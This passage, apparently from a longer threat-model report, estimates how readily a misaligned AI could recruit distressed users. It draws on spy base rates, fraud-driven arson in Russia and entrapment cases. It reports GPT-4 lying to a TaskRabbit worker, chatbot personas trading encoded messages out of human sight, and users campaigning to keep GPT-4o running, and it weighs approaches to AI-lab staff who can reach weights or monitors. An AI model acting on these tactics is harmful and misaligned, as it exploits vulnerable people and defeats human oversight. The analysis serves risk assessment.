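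The best evidence on timing concerns the moment when people say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used software to simulate users saying goodbye 1,200 times on the most popular companion apps. The apps answered 37 per cent of these goodbyes with an emotional appeal to stay. In controlled chats with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. The people who stayed were curious or angry, but did not enjoy the chats more, and the same tactics made them more likely to say they would stop using the app.

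This shows that software can detect a moment of decision and influence what happens next. But staying in a chat for another minute takes almost no effort. The experiments also varied what the chatbot wrote when users said goodbye, but not the timing of the appeal, so they cannot show that the same appeal would have worked less well earlier. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) has a similar limitation. Some of the replies its 120 participants saw stressed scarcity and time pressure, which changes how urgent a message sounds but not when in a person's life it arrives. The "well-timed" part of premise 4 therefore has no direct experimental support, either for people in crisis or for anyone else.

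### Arson by telephone

Human recruiters have already persuaded strangers to commit serious crimes without meeting them. *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, covers people whom phone fraudsters talked into setting fire to military enlistment offices, banks and police cars. Its count begins with the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

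| Year | Attacks that phone fraudsters organised | Attacks in protest against the war |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |
| All | 187 | 93 |

More than two-thirds of the attacks that fraudsters were behind in 2024 took place in two weeks of December. Fraudsters were also behind at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the presidential election that March. Most of the attackers poured dye into ballot boxes or started fires.

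Most of these people seem very unlikely to have acted without the calls. None of the convicted arsonists had taken a clear stand against the war, and courts often described them as patriots or supporters of the president. Such people do not normally attack enlistment offices. These cases are therefore much stronger evidence for the effect of a final push than anything about spies, most of whom volunteered.

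The arsonists, however, resemble Ruth more than Tomas. They had not been wavering over whether to burn down an enlistment office. They did it because the callers had convinced them that they were helping the security services catch criminals. A lie about the nature of an act can therefore move people whom no encouragement would have moved, because it makes the act seem right to them. An AI that relied on deception would not need to find people who were already tempted.

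The callers also created most of the distress themselves. They usually took a victim's savings, and often persuaded the victim to borrow more, before they raised the idea of an attack. Zhumagul Kurbanova, 66, had lost 200,000 roubles (about $2,000) of borrowed money when she set a fire at the door of an enlistment office in St Petersburg in August 2023. She told the court she had wanted the fraudsters to go to jail so that other people would not suffer. The court sentenced her to ten years for terrorism.

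In a few cases, people were facing hardship before the first call. Tuaita Shamsudinova was divorced, worked informally and rented a room with her young son. She never transferred any money to the callers, but set a fire to clear debts that turned out not to exist. Mediazona does not report that the callers chose her for her situation, and it concludes that nobody knows how they pick possible arsonists. Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers* (2023) reported that the authorities believed the callers mainly targeted elderly people. But the suspects in the December 2024 wave included a 20-year-old man and a 17-year-old girl, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024).

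Courts have punished the arsonists but seldom the callers. Mediazona found verdicts in 56 cases. Thirty defendants received suspended sentences and 13 went to prison, five of them on terrorism charges. The longest term was 13 years, for Ekaterina Babaeva, who had brought her 17-year-old son to throw the petrol bomb.

No one knows how often such calls succeed. Most people who lose money to the fraudsters break off contact at that point, and no one has counted the calls that led nowhere. Those who went through with an attack had often been under pressure for days. One 82-year-old spoke to the callers at least 155 times in nine days. Vladimir Vaitzel refused until the caller threatened his family. An 18-year-old student in Moscow also refused, according to his mother, and took his own life the same day. These cases seem to involve sustained pressure more than a single well-timed remark. An AI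 would not need the staff that human fraudsters need to keep up that pressure.

Defendants in these cases have a reason to present themselves as victims, and some may have acted for pay. The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* (2024) cites an unnamed law enforcement source who told the state news agency TASS that fraudsters had offered people money. But in 26 of the 45 published arson verdicts that Mediazona's account draws on, the judges accepted that the callers had deceived the defendant.

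Sabotage that people working for Russia have arranged over messaging apps elsewhere in Europe confirms that remote recruitment works, but pay seems to have mattered more in these cases than any personal crisis. In July 2025 a London court sentenced Dylan Earl, aged 21, to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a warehouse that held aid for Ukraine, on behalf of the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A Lithuanian court convicted a Ukrainian who had set fire to an Ikea shop in Vilnius at 17 after being promised cash and a car. Ukraine's security service has accused Russian handlers of hiring Ukrainian teenagers to plant bombs, including a 17-year-old who died in March 2025 when the one he was carrying exploded.

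### Whose idea it was

Russian judges had the whole file and the defendant in front of them, but even when the facts were similar, they disagreed about how much the callers had contributed and what the defendant would have done without them. In one polling-station case, the judge found that the callers had broken the defendant's will by blackmail. In another, the judge decided that a 70-year-old pensioner had thought of interfering with the election herself and had then sought accomplices.

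American courts face the same question when a defendant claims entrapment, meaning that the authorities induced a crime he was not already inclined to commit. Under federal law, once there is evidence that government agents induced the crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was predisposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they must show he was predisposed before the agents first approached him. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered illegal sexual images of minors after undercover agents wrote to him under false names for more than two years. The majority overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that his willingness was independent of the agents' attention.

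The case of James Cromitie fits the argument about crises more closely. In 2008 an FBI informant posing as a wealthy member of a terrorist group befriended him in Newburgh, New York, and proposed attacks on synagogues and military aircraft. Cromitie talked a lot about violence but did little, and for several weeks in early 2009 he avoided the informant. Then he lost his job at Walmart and got back in touch, saying he needed to make some money. The informant reminded him of an offer of $250,000. That May, police arrested Cromitie and three other men after they placed what they believed were bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx.

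The informant did not cause Cromitie's job loss, and he had made his offer before it happened. Losing the job made Cromitie need the offer more. This is about as close as the public record comes to a personal crisis making a reluctant man willing while someone was ready to use him. However, the informant also had to supply the plan, the fake bombs and the car.

A jury convicted all four men, and each received 25 years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2013, although one of its three judges thought the government had failed to show that Cromitie was predisposed to commit the crimes. The majority relied partly on violent statements that the informant said Cromitie had made early in their acquaintance. In 2023 the trial judge, Colleen McMahon, ordered the early release of Cromitie's three co-defendants and wrote that the real lead conspirator was the United States.

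Entrapment law classifies Ilse and Ruth more easily than Tomas. Ilse was predisposed, and Ruth would have a good defence if agents had worn her down. Tomas would not have acted alone, but he had thought about the crime for weeks and agreed at once when encouraged, which a jury could easily take as proof of predisposition. A conviction in an undercover case therefore shows that the defendant was more willing than Ruth, but not whether he would have acted without the push, as Ilse would, or needed it, as Tomas did.

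### When a chatbot steadies someone

If one conversation can tip Tomas into deleting the files, another could presumably talk him out of it. People in crisis often turn to a chatbot because they want help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who used AI during a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 mental health experts. Many of the adults had turned to a chatbot because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening the people around them.

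The researchers read these accounts through a model from health psychology in which people change their behaviour in stages, from not considering a step, to preparing for it, to taking it. On this view, someone who tells a chatbot about their despair has already shown some readiness to do something constructive. A good response makes them more ready to take a step such as calling a friend, and calms any impulse towards harm. The experts considered contact with other people essential, so the researchers see a chatbot as a way to reach human help, not a replacement for it.

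The study does not show that chatbots prevent harm. It had no comparison group, and each participant described one memorable occasion from memory. Mental Health America recruited the participants through its website and newsletter, and people whom a chatbot had failed badly may have been less able or willing to take part. A man who calls his sister after talking to a chatbot might have called her anyway, which would make him the counterpart of Ilse, one of the three invented people.

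Experiments also offer evidence that software can steady people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which conversations with AI companions eased loneliness. Ajmani and colleagues describe a short online exercise that appeared when Tumblr users searched for terms related to self-harm, and which reduced self-hatred. They also report that people seldom use crisis hotlines when a website displays the number regardless of what they are doing. These findings suggest, but don't prove, that help works better when it arrives at a relevant moment.

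Researchers could ethically test the timing part of premise 4 by randomizing whether a chatbot suggests calling a friend when a volunteer's distress peaks or a day later, then measuring how many volunteers make the call. A large difference would show that timing matters for encouragement in general. It would not show that distressed people respond as readily to encouragement to do harm, because most of them already partly want to call a friend.

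Because of this steadying effect, a misaligned assistant could make a larger difference than any of the persuasion experiments measured. They compared a persuasive AI with a chat about something neutral, but Marek's alternative was an ordinary assistant that would have told him to erase the machines. A misaligned assistant in its place would add encouragement and also take that advice away. However, ordinary assistants may do little to restrain people. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, the model did not openly challenge any participant's plan, though dividing a prize gives an adviser little to object to. Nobody has yet compared an assistant that encourages a wavering person to do harm with one that tries to stop them.

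## Why most people in crisis never betray anyone

A push towards a harmful act works best on people who are already close to it, like Tomas, the invented employee who had twice nearly deleted his employer's backup files. Such people may be very rare. Spy cases give the best idea of how rare they are, because governments count both the people they trust with secrets and the people they catch betraying that trust.

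Wilder compares the number of espionage cases with the number of people who hold clearances. The FBI arrested 12 people for espionage in 1984, and eight members of the American intelligence agencies faced espionage charges in 1985, which the press called the "Year of the Spy". That makes 20 people in two exceptional years. In 2015, 1,220,678 people held an active top secret clearance, and arrests that year were far below the earlier peak. So the base rate of espionage, meaning how common it is across the whole group, is tiny.

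Both of Wilder's numbers are rough. Herbig and *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in a US counterintelligence reader, both give 11 cases for 1985 instead of eight. Wilder probably left out people who worked outside the intelligence agencies. The clearance figure matches the one in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, but it covers only people who were using their top secret access. Including lower clearance levels and people who were eligible but had no current access, the total was 4,249,053. Wilder also compares arrests from the 1980s with a workforce from thirty years later. If half as many people held top secret clearances in 1985, the true rate then was twice as high as Wilder's figures suggest.

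Other counts suggest a lower figure. Only 31 of the 74 Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in the 1980s held a top secret clearance at the time. Among those who began between 1990 and 2015, she found 26 who did, an average of one a year.

### One in 12,200

A worked example shows what these numbers imply for people in crisis. It rests on three assumptions:

- Ten holders of top secret clearances become spies each year, the average for Wilder's two peak years.
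- One holder in ten is in a personal crisis.
- Every one of the ten spies comes from that group.

The first assumption is probably too high, the second is a guess, and the third favors the idea that crises lead to betrayal as much as possible.

Ten spies among 1,220,678 people is about 0.8 per 100,000, or one in 122,000. A tenth of the holders, about 122,000 people, are in crisis, and all ten spies are among them. So about one person in crisis out of every 12,200 betrays their country in a given year, and the others do not. Changing the assumptions makes betrayal rarer still:

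| Spies a year | Share of holders in crisis | Share of spies who were in crisis | People in crisis for each one who spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 12,200 |
| 10 | 25% | 100% | 30,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 24,400 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 122,000 |

These are annual rates. Over a thirty-year career, ten spies a year would add up to roughly one holder in 4,000, if the same people held these jobs throughout. But few people get through thirty years without a divorce, a bereavement or serious money trouble, so the great majority of holders would still have had a crisis and betrayed nobody.

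### What a crisis leaves out

Most people in crisis never betray anyone, partly because a crisis gives a person only some of what betrayal requires. Herbig lists five necessary elements of espionage: an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of internal constraints such as conscience, and external constraints that fail to stop it. A crisis can easily supply the motive and, if Wilder is right about tunnel vision, may also weaken the person's self-control.

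Suppose an analyst's husband leaves her with his gambling debts, which gives her a motive to sell secrets. To become a spy, she would also need four other things: the idea of selling secrets, something worth selling and a buyer, a conscience that allowed it, and a gap in her employer's security. If each of these were true of one indebted analyst in ten, independently of the others, all four would be true of one in 10,000. This figure is close to the one in the worked example only by coincidence, since both rest on invented round numbers. But betrayal can be extremely rare even if no single obstacle to it is very strong.

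*How Core Psychology Also Explains Why People Do Not Become Insider Spies*, on the website NOIR4USA, offers a different explanation. It argues that many people face circumstances similar to those of spies but choose not to spy. It counts 173 confirmed insider spies between 1947 and 2007, against about 5.1 million current clearance holders. These figures don't give a rate, because they compare sixty years of spies with the workforce at one moment. Choice must also be only part of the explanation, because many of those people never thought of spying or met a buyer, and so never faced the choice.

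An AI that wants helpers could suggest betrayal and act as the buyer, but it would find it much harder to overcome a person's conscience.

### Sixty-one thousand false alarms

Rarity also makes the few future spies hard to find. No existing test correctly identifies 90 per cent of future spies while clearing 95 per cent of everyone else, and even one that did would mostly flag people who would never spy.

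Applying the test to all 1,220,678 holders would catch nine of the ten spies. It would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the loyal staff, about 61,000 people, or about 6,800 for every spy caught. For the false alarms to fall to nine, the test could wrongly flag only one loyal person in 136,000.

Screening only people in crisis would cut false alarms from about 61,000 to about 6,100 while still finding nine spies. But this result depends on all ten spies being in crisis, and the odds against any one suspect being a spy would still be almost 700 to one.

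Wilder recognises the difficulty and says that intelligence agencies therefore rely on detailed psychological assessments of individuals. An AI that has listened to millions of people for months might seem able to assess them in a similar way.

Retesting reduces the errors, but slowly. If the agencies retested everyone who failed the first test, using an equally accurate and independent test, about eight spies and 3,000 loyal employees would fail again. A third round would leave about seven spies and 150 loyal employees, and only after a fourth would the two groups be roughly equal in size. Real tests are seldom independent. If a man's bitterness towards his manager misleads the first assessor, it may well mislead the second, and an AI that rereads the same conversations will tend to repeat its mistakes.

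### Reading the cases backwards

Crisis looks like a much stronger predictor in the spy cases than in this arithmetic because investigators start with the spies. They arrest a man, look into his life and find a divorce. Even if they found a crisis in every case, it wouldn't follow that an employee in crisis is likely to spy, though a manager might draw that conclusion.

The share of spies who were in crisis and the share of people in crisis who spy are different quantities. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for getting from one to the other, gives:

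P(spy, given crisis) = P(crisis, given spy) × P(spy) ÷ P(crisis)

In the worked example, the first term on the right is 1, because every spy was in crisis. Multiplying it by the base rate of one in 122,000 and dividing by the tenth of holders who are in crisis gives one in 12,200. A holder in crisis is therefore ten times as likely to spy as the average holder, but the chance is still less than 0.01 per cent.

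Case studies cannot supply the last term, which is how common the same crisis is among people who never offend. About a third of Herbig's offenders were in debt trouble shortly before they began. If a tenth of their colleagues were too, a clearance holder in debt trouble would have about a one in 37,500 chance of being a spy, compared with one in 122,000 for all holders. If a third of their colleagues were in debt trouble, it would not change the chance. Herbig's sources are mostly press reports and books about people who had committed offences, and they contain no count of colleagues in debt trouble.

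After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly selected employees about espionage and security. According to Wilder, they ranked emotional instability linked to ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness as the greatest vulnerability, ahead of drug abuse and illicit sex, with crises over debt, work or depression third. These are opinions about what leads to spying, probably influenced by Ames's case, and they don't show how many employees go through such crises. A similar random survey could measure that if employees answered honestly about their own debts and marriages, but they might hesitate to tell an employer that can take away their clearance.

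A broader definition of a stressor covers events in more spies' lives, but also in more of their loyal colleagues' lives. Shaw and Sellers, for example, include promotions. If half of all clearance holders had gone through some stressful change in the past year, then even if every spy had too, only one stressed person in 61,000 would be a spy.

### The spies nobody caught

The worked example counts arrests, so it misses spies who were never arrested. At the end of the 1980s, the U.S. Naval Institute reported that counterintelligence officials were sure more spies were still active, despite the record number in prison. Herbig also says there are undoubtedly undiscovered cases.

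Some known cases came to light very late. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student in Washington. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the leading Cuba specialist at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for about 17 years. The FBI learned about Velazquez only when it questioned Montes in 2002, and the charges against Velazquez became public in 2013.

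A delay before arrest doesn't by itself make the yearly rate wrong. If ten people start spying every year and the FBI catches all of them ten years later, it still arrests ten people a year, although about a hundred spies are active at any time. The rate is too low only if some spies are never caught, and nobody knows how many escape.

Even a very large number of uncaught spies would change these results less than one might expect. If nine spies escaped for each one arrested, a hundred people a year would become spies. If all of them were in crisis, one in every 1,220 people in crisis would become a spy. The imaginary test would find 90 of them and still raise the same 61,000 false alarms, or more than 670 for each spy it found. If calm spies are the hardest to catch, a smaller share of those who escape would have been in crisis, and the rate among people in crisis would rise by less.

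### The people nobody approached

A stronger objection is that the rate mostly describes people nobody had tried to recruit. In Herbig's terms, many of them had a motive but lacked the idea or the buyer. An AI that supplied both might succeed far more often than one time in 12,200.

By Herbig's figures, about 60 per cent of known offenders since 1990 volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited, so roughly six of the ten spies in the example would be volunteers and four would be recruits. The recruiters' success rate depends on how many people they approached. If they approached 1,000 of the 122,000 people in crisis and four agreed, one approach in 250 worked. About one in 20,000 of the people they left alone became a spy, so an approach would have made betrayal about 80 times as likely. If they approached 20,000 people to get the same four recruits, one approach in 5,000 worked, and an approach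 would have made betrayal only about three times as likely.

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many approaches they make. The other evidence on human recruiters has the same gap, since no one has counted the unsuccessful calls made by Russian phone fraudsters. The base rate is therefore weak evidence about people under active pressure, as the objection holds, but without these counts it can't be replaced with a better figure.

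A recruiter's success rate would also be a poor guide to an AI's, because recruiters choose people who already look promising and drop the ones who don't. Who makes the offer matters too. Friends and relatives brought in many of the known recruits, and a user may trust a chatbot that knows about his divorce more than he would a foreign diplomat.

The objection is most convincing for unwitting helpers like Marek, the invented night worker. We can infer almost nothing from the number of spies about how many people would help an AI that hid what the help was for, because nearly all of the spies knew what they were doing.

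### One in 12,200 of a very large number

Even if betrayal is rare, an AI with enough users might still find many helpers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports an audience of 1.2 billion people a week. If a tenth of them are in crisis, that is 120 million people, and one in 12,200 of those is about 9,800.

The arithmetic behind the estimate of 9,800 willing helpers is correct, but the estimate applies a rate from one group of people to a completely different one.

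People with top secret clearances have been screened, unlike the general public. In 2015 the CIA refused a clearance in 8.5 per cent of the first-time cases it decided, and the National Security Agency refused 6.1 per cent. The FBI and the State Department refused only 0.1 per cent, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center explains that they may drop unsuitable applicants before deciding on a clearance. The agencies also reinvestigate their staff periodically and withdraw some clearances. People who pass all this are probably less likely than the average chatbot user to do serious harm in a crisis. Espionage can also bring a life sentence, so people may be more willing to commit the lesser acts that an AI might want. Both points suggest that 9,800 is too low.

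However, most chatbot users have no secrets to sell and no access to a server room, which lowers the figure, possibly by a huge factor. Herbig found 29 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015 without holding a clearance at the time, among them a truck driver, a taekwondo instructor and a clerk in a pizza parlour. Across the whole study, about a third of those without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had access. The 29 people amount to about one a year out of roughly 200 million American adults. If a tenth of those adults were in crisis and all the offenders came from that tenth, the rate would be one in 20 million people in crisis each year. Among 120 million users in crisis, that would be six people a year.

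The same reasoning gives 9,800 helpers if chatbot users behave like intelligence staff and six if they behave like the American public. Both figures concern espionage, so they don't estimate how many people an AI could recruit, since a person can help an AI without having state secrets. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on access. People can sometimes gain access after they are recruited. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an academic, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a government job with access to secrets. By 1985 he was working at the State Department with a clearance. But that took years, and it worked because Myers was committed to Cuba's cause. Someone who is behind on rent is unlikely to be as committed to an AI's cause.

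The figure of 9,800 has another flaw, which better data on the public would not fix. It counts people who, like the invented Ilse, would act anyway, but the AI would gain only the additional people who act because of its encouragement. If that encouragement doubled the odds, there would be about 9,800 additional people, and if it had no effect there would be none. A large audience would multiply any effect, but it is not evidence that the encouragement has one.

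The number of false alarms also grows with the number of people tested. If an AI applied the imaginary test to 120 million users in crisis, it would find about 8,800 of the 9,800 future betrayers and wrongly pick out about six million other people. An AI could approach them all, which a human intelligence officer could never do, because each conversation takes it very little effort. But it would make around 680 unsuccessful approaches for each promising one, and any of the people wrongly picked out might report it.

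## Whether people in crisis would make useful helpers

An AI that found one of the rare users it could move to a harmful act would gain nothing unless that user could do something it needed. The argument's fifth premise is that some of them could. In the invented story of Marek, the night worker, this was easy because the machine that held the AI's files was in his building and he only had to leave it alone. Few people in crisis work near anything a misaligned AI would want, and most of what it might want done would be harder than Marek's task.

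### Five kinds of help

A helper could offer the AI authorised access, technical skill, money, a pair of hands for an errand, or a public voice. These place different demands on the helper:

| Kind of help | Access | Reliability | Secrecy | Likely effect of acute distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider access | A particular job | High, unless the helper only has to leave something undone | High | May cost the person the job |
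| Technical skill | Often the same systems an insider can reach | High, over many steps | High | Weakens concentration and planning |
| Money | None | Low, for a single payment | Moderate | Often leaves nothing to give |
| Physical errands | Usually none | Moderate | Depends on the errand | The person may arrive late or not at all |
| Public advocacy | None | Low, because others can fill in | None | Small |

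The last column is a judgement based on Wilder's account of tunnel vision, not on tests of how distressed people perform.

Access is the hardest of these to find, and a crisis tends to reduce it. An alert employer may limit what a visibly troubled employee can reach, although the US Army failed to do so with Chelsea Manning. The deeper the crisis, the more likely the person is to resign, go on sick leave or lose their job. If an AI waited until Marek was desperate enough to help, he might no longer have access to the building.

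A capable AI would need someone to carry out its instructions on machines it couldn't reach, and to cope when the instructions didn't match what they found there. It would rarely need that person's technical skill, since it could write the software itself. The work would take patience, which people who sleep badly and worry all day tend to be short of.

People in crisis are also a poor source of money. Debt was the most common trouble Herbig found in the lives of spies, and someone two months behind on rent has no money to lend. But they may accept a payment they would otherwise have refused, as James Cromitie did when he lost his job and went back to the FBI informant.

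### Easily moved, and easily moved back

People who are open to an AI's influence are usually open to other people's as well. If Marek would listen to a chatbot, he might also listen to his brother. Tunnel vision also both helps and hinders the AI. A man who can think only about tonight may agree to something reckless, but he would have trouble remembering an instruction for next Thursday or noticing that a plan has gone wrong.

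A distressed helper's lower reliability matters more in longer tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a calm helper has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and a distressed helper has a 70 per cent chance. In a one-step task, the distressed helper is only somewhat worse. In a five-step task, the calm helper finishes 59 per cent of the time and the distressed helper 17 per cent (0.9 and 0.7 to the fifth power).

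The cases in earlier sections support this only in part. Jeffrey Carney became useful to the East Germans only after they persuaded him to go back to his base. But Thomas Dolce did most of his spying during his wife's illness, perhaps because passing on documents was close enough to his ordinary work that he could manage it. If his family's account is right, Jonathan Gavalas went where Gemini sent him, and the mission failed because no truck came.

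An AI could make up for some of a helper's weaknesses by steadying and reassuring them, as good handlers do with their spies in Wilder's account. It is available at any hour and can repeat an instruction as often as necessary. But it would have to calm Marek enough to follow a plan without calming him so much that he reconsidered. Human recruiters can use money or fear to keep a helper after the crisis passes, but an AI that relied on the crisis alone would lose influence over Marek as he recovered.

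### Hired strangers

The best-known early case of an AI getting a stranger to help it comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, was checking whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs.

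The AI Incident Database reproduces OpenAI's account of what followed. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether the customer was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer.

The testers supplied much of the plan. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical blog post, ARC gave the model the details of a debit card with $250 on it and the task of getting a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, and send back the login. Vice adds that ARC had an early version without special training for the task, and that despite the lie to the worker, ARC judged the model "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources. The test is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have sought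 helpers unasked. It is better evidence that the worker needed only a small job and a plausible excuse to help. Nothing in the account of the test suggests that the worker was in any trouble.

RentAHuman now makes such jobs easy to advertise. The 303 offers that Mehta and Deshkumar collected there had drawn 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per offer. Eight offers sought help with fraudulent accounts or credentials, at a median of $13 per worker, and four sought some form of impersonation, at a median of $60 an hour. So an AI that wanted a person's name on an account could try to buy it, and would probably have several applicants to choose from. But the offers aren't evidence that anyone did the work. Of the 37 offers that posters had closed as completed, 35 listed no worker as having filled the place.

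By its own account, RentAHuman now has more than 787,000 profiles, compared with 539,000 registered workers two weeks after its launch, though many of those people may never do a job. Its entry with the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for robotics companies and an experimental AI-managed laundromat.

One reporter's attempt to work for AI agents suggests that the employers may be less dependable than the workers. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of WIRED offered himself for $5 an hour and heard from no one. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He took a taxi to another job, putting up flyers, but learned on arrival that the flyers weren't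 ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job was advertising for AI start-ups.

The flower delivery also shows the limit of hired help. Rogers would have reached the office of a leading AI developer, but couriers seldom get much further than the front desk.

### Helpers who don't know what they are doing

An AI doesn't need to find someone willing to do harm if it can make the harmful act look innocent, as the phone fraudsters did with the Russian arsonists. Krook compares such an AI to the mastermind of a heist film, who may be the only person who knows the whole plan while the others know only their own parts. He quotes an offer on RentAHuman in which an agent asked for someone to bring its user, David, a cold Pepsi at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026. That errand was presumably harmless, but whoever accepted it would have had to trust the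 agent about its purpose, and a request to deliver a parcel would have seemed no more suspicious.

People who don't know the purpose of a task have no reluctance for a crisis to overcome, so a cheerful person is as good a helper as a desperate one, and probably better. But people who don't know the purpose also can't improvise when something goes wrong. Krook observes that in heist films the original plan almost always fails, and the mastermind has to think of another.

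*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez's survey of Reddit users who had begun to act for a chatbot persona, describes a case of unwitting help. Two personas conversed through posts on their users' accounts, then switched to an encoding that people cannot read without a decoder. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence. The encoded text was corrupted in places and its spelling was much worse, but the users had still given the chatbots a way to exchange messages, presumably without knowing what they were posting.

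### Users who are attached to the AI

The users Lopez described wanted to help, which made them more persistent than hired workers. Many dropped their previous interests and posted about little except their persona. Some published guides to preserving a persona's description so that it could reappear in another model, and the guides were clear enough for people without technical skill to follow.

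They did less well when the work needed judgement. Lopez calls the documents in which some personas planned a new civilisation "very silly", and moderators of ordinary forums soon removed the flood of posts. Many users also recovered, most often after the chatbot told them a lie that was too obvious.

It isn't clear that distress motivated the users. A commenter on the post argued that they may have acted out of misguided altruism, believing that a sentient being was in trouble. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but thought that the chatbots had also given people an inflated sense of their own importance. On either view, the users kept going because of a belief about the AI, which someone with a stable life could also hold.

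The campaign to save GPT-4o was much larger and more conventional. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and brought it back within days. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's conversational style. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them with GPT-4o mini. About 11 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about collective action, such as petitions. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*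 (2026) found signs of attachment in about 27 per cent of 1,482 posts, and of practical dependence in about 13 per cent. Neither study measured how many of these users were in a personal crisis.

The campaigners did more than post. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relays reporting by WIRED, mentions a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, as well as letters to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users planned street protests, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported that some tried to build their own versions of the model. In May, TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* reported that fans had rented a screen in Times Square to celebrate the model's second birthday. *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese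 technology site IT之家, found supporters still campaigning in October, eight months after the retirement.

If GPT-4o had aimed to stay in operation, these people would have helped it, since their protests in August 2025 kept it available for about six more months. Nothing suggests that the model organised the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment a safety problem in itself. Lopez infers that future models will know the tactic works. But OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal in February 2026, so the tactic worked only once. The supporters could speak publicly and spend some money, but they had no access to the servers.

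### What a crisis adds

People in crisis could be useful for public advocacy and simple errands, so the mismatch between what the AI needs and what they can supply doesn't apply to these tasks. But the AI could get the same help without exploiting a crisis, from people who are paid, are attached to it, or don't know what they're helping with. The paid arson attacks in Europe suggest that money may even be enough for some serious crimes.

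People in crisis would be poorly suited to providing large sums of money, doing long technical work or running a secret operation for months. The more a task depends on steadiness, the less sense it makes for an AI to choose helpers because they are in crisis.

That leaves short acts by people who already have access, such as approving a request, skipping a check or leaving a row of machines running. These need neither skill nor stamina. Someone who would refuse a bribe, see through a lie and feel no affection for the AI may still, on one bad night, stop caring about his employer. A crisis adds most to the AI's chances of getting help in these few cases, and Marek's story is one of them. Even then, the AI might get what it wanted without persuading anyone, since an exhausted worker sometimes forgets to check things.

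A crisis could also matter earlier, by leading somebody to become attached to an AI. Gavalas reportedly turned to Gemini for comfort during his divorce, and Lopez thought that mental illness was among the strongest predictors of falling under a persona's influence. If a crisis does lead to attachment, the months of companionship that follow would matter more than a well-timed final attempt at persuasion, and the helper might still be devoted to the AI after the crisis was over.

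### When the user works for the AI's developer

The most serious reply to the mismatch argument is that an AI may need only one helper, and a few users have the access it would need. The clearest examples are employees of AI companies, some of whom can reach a model's weights, change its training, or adjust the software that monitors it.

Useful access would be far less rare among people who confide in a model that staff use on the company's own systems, because all of them are employees. Their work with the model may also show what each of them can do. An engineer who spends ten hours a day with the model on a difficult project might well mention that his marriage is ending, much as the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed drifted from work questions to personal ones.

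However, few people would both have useful access and be in crisis. If 500 people at a developer have useful access and one in ten is in crisis during a given year, the AI would have 50 people to approach. The previous section considered two possible success rates for human recruiters, one in 250 approaches and one in 5,000. If the AI approached all 50 people every year, it would gain a witting helper about once every five years at the higher rate and once a century at the lower. Both rates are guesses from spy cases, and the AI might do better if it hid what the favour was for. An AI that needed one particular engineer's access would have even fewer people to try.

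These employees are also unusually hard to fool. Many of them know that a model might try to avoid being shut down, and they would recognise a suggestion to spare a copy of it as a warning sign. Not all of them are fond of their product, either. Wu records that in November 2025, while thousands of users were campaigning for GPT-4o, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. However, knowing how a system works does not protect people from grief or exhaustion, and the users Lopez describes include successful software developers.

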